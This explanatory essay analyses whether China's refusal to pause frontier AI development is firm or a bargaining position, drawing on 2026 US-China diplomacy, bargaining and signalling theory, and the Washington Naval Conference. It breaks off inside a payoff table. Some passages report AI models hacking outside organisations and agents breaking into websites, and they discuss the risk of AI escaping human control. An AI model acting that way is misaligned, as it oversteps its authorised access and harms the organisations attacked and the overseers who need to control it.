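# Is China's refusal to pause AI development credible? How to judge claims about a rival's incentives

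## The claim that China will not pause AI

On 8 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that the United States could not stop building more powerful artificial intelligence because China would carry on. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes him as saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Bessent was speaking in Washington at an event of the news site Breitbart, and Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* took his remarks as aimed at Americans who object to large data centres near their homes. He also leads the American side in AI talks with China, so his remark carries more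 weight than a finance minister's aside normally would.

In the same month, Beijing rejected American calls for a slowdown (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). On 26 September, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump told reporters that the "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

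Bessent and Trump gave different reasons. Bessent's reason was China's behaviour, so it would no longer apply if China agreed to stop. Trump's was the American lead, which he put at a year or more and said he meant to keep. That reason would still apply whatever China agreed to. The Center for American Progress saw the same ambiguity in Bessent's remark alone, which could be read optimistically to mean that Chinese cooperation could change the American calculation, or pessimistically to mean that it would not.

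### What would stop in a pause

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI follow, but the size of the gap is disputed. Trump puts it at a year or more, while KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes Chinese models as just as capable by some measures. Training such a model, which means fitting it to vast amounts of data, takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers both. Because compute is physical, a government can restrict its sale, as the United States does with advanced chips, and inspectors might be able to count it.

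A pause is a halt to training AI systems more capable than existing ones, for a set period or until set conditions are met. Companies could still sell and run their existing models, and researchers could still study them. "Pacing the frontier", a common phrase in Washington in autumn 2026, is looser and covers anything that moderates the speed of development. The phrase echoes an open letter that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed and that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed, although the letter does not define the mechanisms. The signatories fear losing control of AI. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and their capabilities may grow faster than people can learn to understand and restrain them. A pause would give people more time to learn how.

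Companies have already paused briefly on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies paused training on new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. Each decision bound only the company that made it, unlike a national pause, which can take several forms.

### Unilateral, mutual and verified pauses

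In a unilateral pause, one country stops regardless of what the other does. For this kind of pause, "China won't pause" could mean that China will not stop first and alone, which is very probably true and just as true of the United States. It could also mean that China would not follow if the United States stopped. That is a forecast of how Beijing would react to a situation that has never arisen. This second reading fits Bessent's sentence best, since he pictures the United States standing still while China moves.

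A mutual pause binds each country only while the other also pauses. Under such a proposal, the claim that China will not pause AI has to mean that Beijing would reject an offer to stop together. That refusal would do the United States little harm, because the pause would never begin and American companies would go on training models. The claim is a reason to expect talks to fail, but it does not justify withholding the offer.

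Negotiating has its own costs. The Los Angeles Times warned in May 2026 that talks could follow a familiar pattern, in which Beijing pleads that it is behind and wins concessions. It cited China's entry into the World Trade Organization as a precedent that Washington regrets. The larger danger is that China agrees to a mutual pause but secretly continues development while the United States stops. "China won't pause" would then mean that China would cheat, and that claim would need evidence other than China's public refusals.

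A verified pause is a mutual pause in which each party uses inspections, records and technical measures to check that the other is keeping the agreement. Applied to a verified pause, the claim means that Beijing would refuse even a deal that both sides could check, or would find a way round the checks. A government might refuse such a deal because it prefers the race, or because it wants mutual restraint but does not want foreigners inside its data centres. Outsiders would see the same refusal in either case.

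Verification would require access to American technology as well as Chinese. On 26 September, Trump said of sharing American technology with China, "I'm not looking to open it up." Inspectors would need some of the access he was ruling out.

Chinese officials could also make each version of the claim about the United States. An official could tell an audience in Beijing that China cannot pause because the Americans won't, and cite Trump's remark about brakes as evidence.

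### Official talks, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI for about three years, with one long gap. The Los Angeles Times traces the contacts to a 2023 summit in Woodside, California, where President Biden and Xi authorised a diplomatic effort on the dangers of AI. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks disappointed the Americans. In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

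Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they had not seemed particularly interested. Officials said the team changed its mind because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that appeared in spring 2026 and that people in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon.

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the delegations were discussing "guardrails" and would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent added that keeping the American lead was of the utmost importance, and that Beijing wanted to talk because of it. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI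 (South China Morning Post, 2026).

On September 16, eight days after saying that America could not pause, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing shared risks with China, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*. On the 20th he spent twelve hours with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. According to Reporter.gr's *Μπέσεντ*, a Greek account of his remarks afterwards, he hoped both sides could agree on the risks from uncontrolled AI agents and from non-state actors with cyber or biological weapons, but he did not include the speed of development among those risks.

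The Washington summit followed within days. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, with its next meeting by November. It also announced a channel through which each government could alert the other to serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told the broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger for an alert is an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country. He added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report such incidents to them.

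The Center for American Progress had published a list of five results it wanted from the September talks, which gives a rough measure of how far they got. The list included the incident channel and a date for further meetings. It also included an agreed definition of the threats that would oblige both countries to slow down and a joint statement from the two presidents about loss of control, but the governments announced neither of these. The think tank also advised the American side to ask China directly whether it was open to mechanisms for pacing, but no public account of the summit shows that anyone asked. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought even these limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it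 can catch up.

In the second week of November, Bessent described the new dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The two sides would promptly warn each other of serious incidents and exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out that the arrangement included no commitment to slow AI development.

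### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Their governments' accounts of the AI discussion do not match.

The Chinese version is short. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks" of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, in a run of topics that also includes online fraud and Taiwan. The one thing it reports the two sides as having agreed is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. (It also still writes "artificial intelligence", although the White House had announced in September that both sides would use Trump's term.)

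The American version includes an agreement. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff (2026) reported his statement alongside Xinhua's. Trump went further at the White House on 20 November, announcing that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. At the same press conference, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins," which Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quoted from CBS.

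Both sides may have reported the meeting accurately, since an hour's conversation can easily produce an understanding that one party prefers not to publish. Still, a promise that only the Americans have announced is poor evidence of what China thinks it has promised. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* noted that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or who would monitor it, and Bessent stressed that competition would continue. Even if his account is accurate, the agreement governs who may order an attack and does not restrict the training of new models.

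The rivalry over compute continued that same week. On 16 November the Trump administration announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Two months after the incident channel was announced, the same newspaper described it as something the governments had agreed in principle to explore. Trump and Xi planned to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. At the start of that month, both sides were collecting bargaining chips for the meeting, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026).

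As of early December 2026, no public agreement between the two countries commits either of them to slow AI development. Three summits have each produced more talks, which can be interpreted in different ways. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks the Chinese leadership's goal was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". On that view, the dialogue is a polite refusal. But the talks have also moved from whether to discuss AI at all to incident warnings and testing practices, and the American side has been no keener than the Chinese to put the pace of development on the agenda.

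### The argument in four premises

Bessent's sentence is too short to be a complete argument. Written out in full, with the steps that he left unsaid, it runs roughly like this:

1. China refuses to pause.
2. The refusal is firm: it would survive any offer that the United States could realistically make.
3. If China did sign an agreement, it would cheat, and nobody would find out in time.
4. If China will not stop, or if nobody can tell whether it has stopped, the United States should not stop either.

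Therefore the United States should not pause.

The first premise, that China will not pause AI, is the one officials can support with quotations, but those quotations may not show that China would refuse a mutual pause. When foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded critically on 14 September, he was answering a question about an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. KPBS reports that Amodei had called for both a global slowdown and keeping advanced chips out of China. China could reject that package without having decided how it would respond to a White House offer of a mutual pause, and there is no public record of such an offer.

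This is why the second premise has to be separate. A refusal can be firm, or it can be a bargaining refusal, which a government makes to get better terms and would drop for a good enough offer. A government could say "We will not slow down" in either case. Trump said the same thing, and his words need the same scrutiny. He may have been stating a settled policy, or he may have been declining to make a concession before anyone had offered something in return.

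Under premise 2, China would not sign an agreement to pause, and under premise 3, it would not keep to one it had signed. Either premise, if true, is enough to defeat the case for a mutual pause, so anyone who wants one has to answer both. If China firmly refused to sign, a pause would fail even if inspectors could catch every violation. It would also fail if cheating were undetectable, however eager Beijing was to sign.

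The fourth premise has little to do with China. It rests on a comparison between the danger of falling behind a rival and the danger of building systems that nobody can control, and it depends on how large the American lead is. Trump's own estimate weakens the premise, because if the United States is a year or more ahead, it could presumably pause for a few months and still lead, unless the pause helped China catch up faster. Advocates of a unilateral pause have to refute only this premise, so they can grant everything Bessent believes about China.

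## When a refusal can be believed

Bessent's argument depends on China's refusal being firm as well as sincere. A refusal is sincere if the speaker means it at the time, and firm if it would also survive any offer the other side could realistically make. A homeowner who honestly tells a caller that her house is not for sale, then sells it a month later to someone who offers twice its value, gave a sincere refusal but not a firm one. Proof that Chinese officials mean their refusals would therefore not establish premise 2, because the officials might refuse on the terms they expect but agree on better ones.

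Governments can also feign willingness. One that has firmly decided against a pause may say it is happy to discuss one, because talks require little of it and a flat "no" would lose it goodwill. The Taiwanese political scientist Kuo Yu-jen suspects China's leaders of something like this. Anyone who judged such a government by its tone would wrongly conclude that it was willing to pause.

The word "realistically" matters in the definition because firmness depends partly on what the other side is prepared to give up. If Beijing would pause only in return for Taiwan, the refusal is firm for practical purposes, because no American president could agree to that. If it would pause in return for access to advanced American chips, the refusal is a bargaining refusal, even if many in Washington would think that too much to give up.

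### Why governments hide what they would accept

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly for both sides. If they can divide whatever is in dispute, or compensate each other, there should be a settlement that both prefer to war. One of his answers is that each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that its rival does not, and can gain by misstating them. Honesty would reveal the settlement, but each government also wants better terms for itself, and exaggerating its strength or resolve helps it get them.

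Fearon makes the point with a simple model. State A decides how much to take from state B, which can give way or fight. A does not know how bad a war would be for B. Before A decides, B can announce which interests it would fight for. This announcement is cheap talk, meaning that B loses nothing by making it, even if it is false. If A took less whenever B sounded resolute, B would sound resolute whether or not it was, and A would have no reason to listen. A therefore makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

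Fearon's main historical case is July 1914. On July 21 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, and Russia went to war. But German leaders gave it little weight because they knew Russia had a motive to say it whether or not it was true. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

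The Germans took a firm refusal for a bluff. Bessent's critics would accuse him of the opposite error, taking a bluff for a firm refusal. The theory supports neither error. It implies that a government's "no" does little to show whether it is bluffing, not that governments that say "no" usually are.

Fearon's two states have opposed interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) covers the case where the interests of speaker and listener partly overlap. In its model, the speaker in effect reveals only a range within which the truth lies, and talk becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

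Suppose a government knows the smallest package of concessions for which it would sign a treaty, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Its rival thinks every value equally likely and wants to offer exactly that minimum. The government wants ten points more than its minimum, but not more, because an extravagant demand might end the talks. Each side considers an offer above its ideal as bad as one equally far below it. The government cannot credibly name a number, because it would add ten to its minimum, the rival would subtract ten, and the government would then add twenty.

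It can, however, credibly say whether its minimum is above or below 30. The rival then offers the middle of the stated range, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". A government whose minimum is exactly 30 would like 40, which is halfway between the two offers, so it gains nothing by lying. Governments with lower minimums prefer 15 and those with higher ones prefer 65, so they tell the truth too. But if the government wants 25 extra points instead of ten, the rival can learn nothing from what it says.

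According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can reveal everything to a listener who wants exactly the same thing, but talk conveys no information when one side's gain is the other's loss. The United States and China are somewhere in between. Both would suffer if an AI system escaped human control, so their warnings to each other about accidents deserve some credence. A refusal to slow down deserves less, because it concerns who should lead and what each should give up for a pause, where their interests diverge much more.

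*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports experiments in which senders' messages contained more truth than the theory predicts, and receivers relied on them more. The effect may be weaker for foreign ministries, which have had more practice than most experimental subjects. Fearon also allows that a state which expects to deal with the same rival repeatedly may tell the truth to protect its reputation. Public statements therefore provide some evidence, though it is weak.

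### Signals that cost something

A government's statements are more informative when making them requires a sacrifice. The size of the sacrifice matters less than who would be willing to make it. Fearon's condition is that a less resolved state might not want to send the same signal. If a government that is only bargaining would make the sacrifice as readily as one that firmly refuses to pause, the sacrifice doesn't help distinguish them.

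Fearon's later article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A government sinks costs when it spends something at the outset that it cannot recover, and Fearon's example is mobilising troops. A government ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, usually by making a public vow that voters or colleagues would punish it for abandoning. Honest and dishonest governments both bear sunk costs, but an honest government that ties its hands never suffers the penalty. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal.

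The economist Thomas Schelling put forward the idea of tied hands in the 1950s, when Washington needed a way to convince others that it would go to war for distant allies (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*).

A new AI data centre costs billions, but it is a poor signal of a firm refusal. It could keep running existing models during a pause, and its owner could use it to bargain beforehand. A law that forbade the government to sign any limit on AI training would be a stronger signal, because a government that hoped to sign one in return for concessions would not want such a law. A leader's boast that his country will never slow down falls somewhere between the two, and its strength as a signal depends on what he would lose by taking it back.

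### Refusals that come from doubt

Two rivals can also fail to agree even when neither hides anything. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather they both lived in peace than risk a gunfight. No sheriff can enforce a truce, so neither can believe the other's promise to keep one. They can't build trust by trial and error either, because the one who trusts wrongly may be killed. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Better information about motives would not solve it, because each man already fully understands the other's.

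*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to AI and puts more weight on the commitment problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem in an AI pause, where both countries benefit from mutual restraint but each still has a reason to advance in secret.

Better inspections might persuade a government that refuses because it fears being cheated, but they would not persuade one that prefers to race. A refusal based on distrust is a bargaining refusal if some realistic set of checks would end it. Otherwise it is firm, even if the government would like a deal it could rely on.

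A refusal may also rest on a mistaken forecast. Fearon imagines two states that dispute $100 and would each lose $20 by fighting over it. If both think they have an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If each is certain of victory, war looks worth $80 to both, and no division of the $100 can give them both that much.

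Something like this happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russian leaders refused. Their refusal was sincere, but it was based on the seriously mistaken belief that Japan was too weak to attack. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances in a war at fifty-fifty. The Japanese could not correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians would not have believed them and explaining their plans would have helped Russia.

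Washington and Beijing may hold similarly incompatible forecasts. Trump may expect to keep the American lead, while Chris McGuire believes China expects to close it. A refusal based on such a forecast could soften without any new offer once one side had reason to think it was losing.

Fearon goes further and argues that rational states hardly ever face a true deadlock over war, because fighting always destroys something that both sides could have saved. That doesn't necessarily apply to AI, because a government might expect to gain at least as much from a race as it loses, in which case avoiding the race may save nothing.

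### How much one "no" should change a belief

Outsiders can't observe how firm a government's refusal is, but they can ask how much more likely a piece of evidence would be if the refusal were firm than if it were bargaining. The probability of the evidence in the first case divided by its probability in the second is the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, multiplying the prior odds that the refusal is firm by this ratio gives the updated odds. Evidence with a ratio near one should hardly change anybody's mind, however dramatic it is.

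Imagine a government that has been asked to pause AI development. An observer initially thinks it 50% likely that any refusal would be firm. The government then publicly says no. Suppose a firm refuser would do this with probability 0.95 and a bargainer with probability 0.80, since bargainers seldom open by saying yes. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the probability she gives to a firm refusal to 54%.

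Next, its rival makes a concrete offer. The two countries would stop together, inspectors would check both, and neither would give up more than the other. The government rejects this too. If a firm refuser would reject such an offer with probability 0.90 and a bargainer with probability 0.20, the ratio is now 4.5, and her belief rises to 84%.

| What the observer sees | Probability if firm | Probability if bargaining | Belief that the refusal is firm |
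|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% |
| A public "no" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Rejection of a concrete, verified and balanced offer | 0.90 | 0.20 | 84% |

The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for China or the United States. They show where the information comes from. If the government had accepted the offer, or asked for changes and kept negotiating, the ratio for that step would have been 0.10 to 0.80, and her belief that the government is firm would have dropped to 13%. She can learn a lot from an offer, whichever way the government answers, because the two kinds of government would probably answer differently.

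A government that wanted a pause might well reject an offer that lacked inspections, because it feared cheating, or one that froze a large American lead, because it wanted a fairer deal. If the bargainer's chance of rejecting such a lopsided offer is raised to 0.70, the rejection increases the observer's belief only from 54% to 60%.

When ten spokespeople refuse in public by reading out the same policy, the last nine refusals add little evidence, because after hearing the first she could have predicted the rest whichever kind of government it was. If she mistakenly treated all ten as independent evidence, her belief would rise to about 85%, as much as the rejected offer raised it.

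The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began at 80% would be at about 96% after both observations, and someone who began at 20% would be at about 57%. They would still disagree, but both would have raised their estimates, and they could argue about the probabilities instead of about China in general.

### The Washington Naval Conference

The naval conference of 1921–22 is an unusually good test of these ideas because one side was reading the other's instructions to its delegates. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened it on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the great naval powers stop building battleships and scrap many of those they had. American, British and Japanese strength would then be in the ratio 10:10:6, which historians usually write as 5:5:3. Japan's delegates insisted on seven to America's ten.

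According to the historian John Ferris (2016), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, naval officers on both sides thought this seemingly small gap would affect, and might decide, whether Japan could hold off the American fleet in a war. An observer in 1921 could reasonably have argued that Japan's refusal to accept six was firm.

But Washington had a codebreaking bureau, run by Herbert Yardley, that was reading the delegates' telegrams. According to a U.S. Army account, it deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. A history from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, says the messages showed that Japan would settle for less than its negotiators were asking. In the best-known cable, sent on 28 November and later published in Yardley's memoirs, Tokyo told the delegates to avoid a clash with Britain and America and to do their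 utmost for the existing demand. If they had to, they could fall back to 10:6.5. As a last resort they could accept 10:6, and should then try to get a freeze on fortifications in the Pacific. Hughes held out for 10:6, and Japan agreed in December.

Japan would probably have demanded seven in public whether or not it was prepared to take six, so the demand had a likelihood ratio close to one. The cable's ratio was very high, because a government determined to have seven would have been very unlikely to send its own negotiators a list of fallback positions. Tokyo also had no reason to bluff in a private instruction that it did not expect the Americans to see.

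Ferris doubts that the cables decided the outcome. Britain and the United States both wanted the 5:5:3 ratio and had strong bargaining positions, and the New York Times had guessed the least Japan would accept without seeing the decrypts. The decrypts are therefore better evidence of what Japan would accept than of why it accepted it.

Britain, like Japan, retreated from a proud position. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* notes that Prime Minister David Lloyd George had refused to give up Britain's standing as the leading naval power. His government then signed a treaty that gave the United States naval equality.

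Japan got a lot in return for accepting six. The three powers promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, though not Hawaii or Singapore. An American fleet would have had to fight Japan far from any strong base, which made Japan's six worth more. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap, and in return Britain and America were allowed to keep or build extra ships. Ferris adds that Japan scrapped far fewer ships than Britain or America. He thinks its real sacrifice was giving up part of its position on the Asian mainland.

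Japan had the weakest of the three navies, and Ferris thinks it would have fallen dramatically behind if all three powers had kept building without a treaty. The powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. Afterwards the United States did not fund the navy the treaty allowed it, and the real balance moved towards 5:4:3, with Britain in front. Japan's refusal of 10:6 was sincere, because it wanted more ships, but it accepted the ratio once the rest of the package was good enough.

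Some Japanese officers would have refused anyway. Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, wanted to hold out for seven, but the navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, overruled him. Both kinds of refusal can therefore exist within a single government. A foreigner who talked only to Kato Kanji would have made the wrong forecast.

At Geneva in 1927 Japan renewed its demand for seven-tenths, asking for a ratio of 5:5:3.5 in lighter warships. The conference collapsed, chiefly because Britain and America quarrelled about cruisers. At London in 1930 the Japanese government accepted another compromise, which infuriated admirals who thought it had surrendered the country's security. Over the next few years those who agreed with the admirals became dominant.

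By 1934 Japan was no longer asking for a 10:7 ratio. In September the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported that it would demand equality with Britain and the United States, according to The World War II Multimedia Database. On 29 December Japan gave the required notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. In January 1936 it walked out of a conference in London because the others would not accept equality. The Washington treaty lapsed at the end of that year.

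Britain tried once more in 1937. A telegram in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* describes its plan to tell Japan that the other naval powers had agreed to limit battleship guns to 14 inches, so that Japan would have to decide whether to be the only one to refuse. Japan rejected the limit, and that November it began building the *Yamato*, with 18-inch guns.

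Japan's refusal by this time looks firm because the government had done more than make speeches. It had given formal notice, turned down specific proposals and accepted the risk of a building race against two richer countries. A government that only wanted a better ratio might have threatened all this but would have been much less likely to go through with it. Still, any judgement of firmness applies only to a particular time, since Japan had been bargaining over the same kind of ship in 1921 and was no longer doing so in 1936.

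### An American refusal seen from Beijing

An analyst in Beijing could ask the same questions about Washington. Her evidence would include Bessent's statement that America cannot pause and Trump's remark about brakes. An administration firmly opposed to a pause would say both things, but one willing to consider a mutual pause would very probably say them too if it did not want to reveal that before talks, especially when its chief negotiator was defending data centres to an American audience. On the illustrative figures above, her confidence that the refusal is firm should rise from 50% to about 54%. Trump's remark would add little to Bessent's, since both men speak for the same administration.

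She might next look for signals that require a sacrifice. The administration's chip limits of 16 November presumably cost American firms some business. That fits a government set on keeping its lead, but it also fits one that was collecting things to trade away in Miami a month later, so the likelihood ratio is again close to one.

It is harder to say whether Trump has tied his hands. His promise not to brake seems to bind him only weakly, but it hasn't been tested. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country gained by it. But Americans also heard Trump's promise, and some of them might resent a reversal. He could respond by presenting a mutual pause as a concession he had won from Xi.

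Patell and Guest mainly discuss American promises, particularly how Washington could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two difficulties that would also affect how Beijing viewed a promised pause. First, a penalty large enough to bind the United States today might look trivial once AI had made the country far stronger. Second, leaders change their minds or leave office, so a promise that is honest now may not reflect the next president's intentions. Beijing has recent experience of this, since Trump's team at first showed little interest in the AI dialogue that Biden's team had begun.

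A possible change of government also weakens a refusal. Trump's "no" binds his successor even less than a treaty would, so a Chinese analyst would be wrong to treat it as America's permanent position. Americans can make the same mistake about China. Xi faces no election, so his preferences may last longer, but that alone does not make him more likely to refuse a good offer.

She would also have to decide how far to treat American companies' actions as evidence about their government. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power. On that view, the short pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic might look like a sign that Washington was open to restraint, though they do not show what the White House would accept.

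The best evidence would be Washington's answer to a concrete Chinese offer of a mutual pause, with inspectors in both countries and equal burdens. No public account of the 2026 summits records such an offer. Trump's comment about not opening up American technology suggests he would refuse, but he was talking about sharing technology with China. Nobody had asked him about inspections in return for a Chinese halt.

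Either government could propose a balanced pause, and would learn more from the reply than from another year of speeches. But it would also reveal roughly what terms it would accept, and a rival that was only bargaining could then ask for a little more.

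## What China would gain or lose from a pause

Until somebody makes Beijing a concrete offer, the best clue to how it would respond is what it stands to gain or lose from a pause. A government that would be better off in a mutual pause than in a race has a reason to accept one on some terms, whatever its spokesmen say, while one that would be worse off has a reason to refuse even a perfectly verified deal.

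If the United States and China can each either pause or advance, there are four possible outcomes: both pause, only the United States pauses, only China pauses, or neither pauses. A payoff is the value a government places on an outcome, counting everything it cares about. Whether Beijing's refusal is firm depends largely on how it ranks the four outcomes by payoff.

### Three ways to rank the outcomes

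*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) sets out the rankings that political scientists use most often. Three of them fit the argument about AI.

| China's ranking | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Only the US pauses | Both pause | Only the US pauses |
| Second | Both pause | Only the US pauses | Both race |
| Third | Both race | Both race | Both pause |
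| Worst | Only China pauses | Only China pauses | Only China pauses |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both get longer sentences if both inform than if both keep quiet. If China ranked the outcomes this way, it would prefer a mutual pause to a race, but would most prefer to advance while the United States paused.

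In a stag hunt, hunters have surrounded a stag. They will all eat well if everyone stays in place, but any of them can run off after a rabbit. If a pause worked this way, China would not want to cheat while the United States was keeping to it, and would race only because it feared that the United States would.

In a deadlock game, China prefers the race to a mutual pause. Oye points out that one player with this preference is enough to rule out any gain from cooperation.

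Suppose the United States offers to stop if China does, with inspections on both sides. In a stag hunt, the inspections reassure China that the United States has stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, they can also make cheating unprofitable, because the Americans would notice and start again. Only deadlock would lead China to refuse every offer of this kind. An offer that included something else, such as access to advanced chips, could change how China ranks the outcomes.

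Fear can prevent cooperation even in a stag hunt. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observes that a hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today may chase the rabbit even though he prefers venison and trusts his companions. States can usually take a bigger risk on cooperation than he can, because they are hard to destroy and have time to react if another state cheats them. A government that thought a secret AI advance could quickly become decisive would feel more like the starving hunter.

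Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It omitted the case in which neither did. Bessent's remark that America cannot pause because China won't similarly omits the possibility that both would pause.

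Advocates of a pause can make the opposite mistake and take a common interest for granted. Oye cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner, who advised analysts who see a conflict to consider deadlock before asking why the two sides failed to cooperate. This is good advice, but a race can happen under any of the three rankings, so we can't infer the ranking from the race alone.

### Why the models disagree

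Scholars model the AI race as different games, largely because they assume different dangers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the think tank RAND, begins with a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds the accumulating risks that AI will be misused, pursue the wrong goals or spread to other actors.

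Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the choice between racing and restraint is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. A race for that advantage could start a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or overturn the winner's own political order. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If one country races alone, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

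Babic and Wong (2026) also see a stag hunt, but with less extreme stakes. In their version, both sides would benefit partly by avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins because one side overestimates the other.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which greater danger can turn a deadlock into something like a prisoner's dilemma. Players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Two safe players earn 1 each, and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If only one player is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. A single round is therefore a deadlock, since both players do better if both are unsafe. But the risk from unsafe choices builds up over the race. Once being unsafe in every round carries more than about a 13% chance of losing everything, two players who are always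 safe can expect to finish ahead of two who are always unsafe. Being unsafe still earns more in each round, so the race has become something like a prisoner's dilemma.

### Gan's payoffs

Gan's model of an AI agreement lets us see how much each of these considerations matters. In the model, a country values survival at Y, regardless of who controls AI, and strategic control at an additional Z. Its share of that control in a contested race is χ (chi), and the two countries' shares sum to one. Developing AI costs c in total, while pausing costs a smaller amount, d. The probability of catastrophe is p₀ if neither country advances, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do.

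| Outcome for China | Gan's name for it | Payoff | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the US pauses | Breakout | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 3.2 |
| Both pause | Cooperation | (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d | 2.5 |
| Both race | Race | (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c | 1.0 |
| Only China pauses | Waiting | (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.6 |

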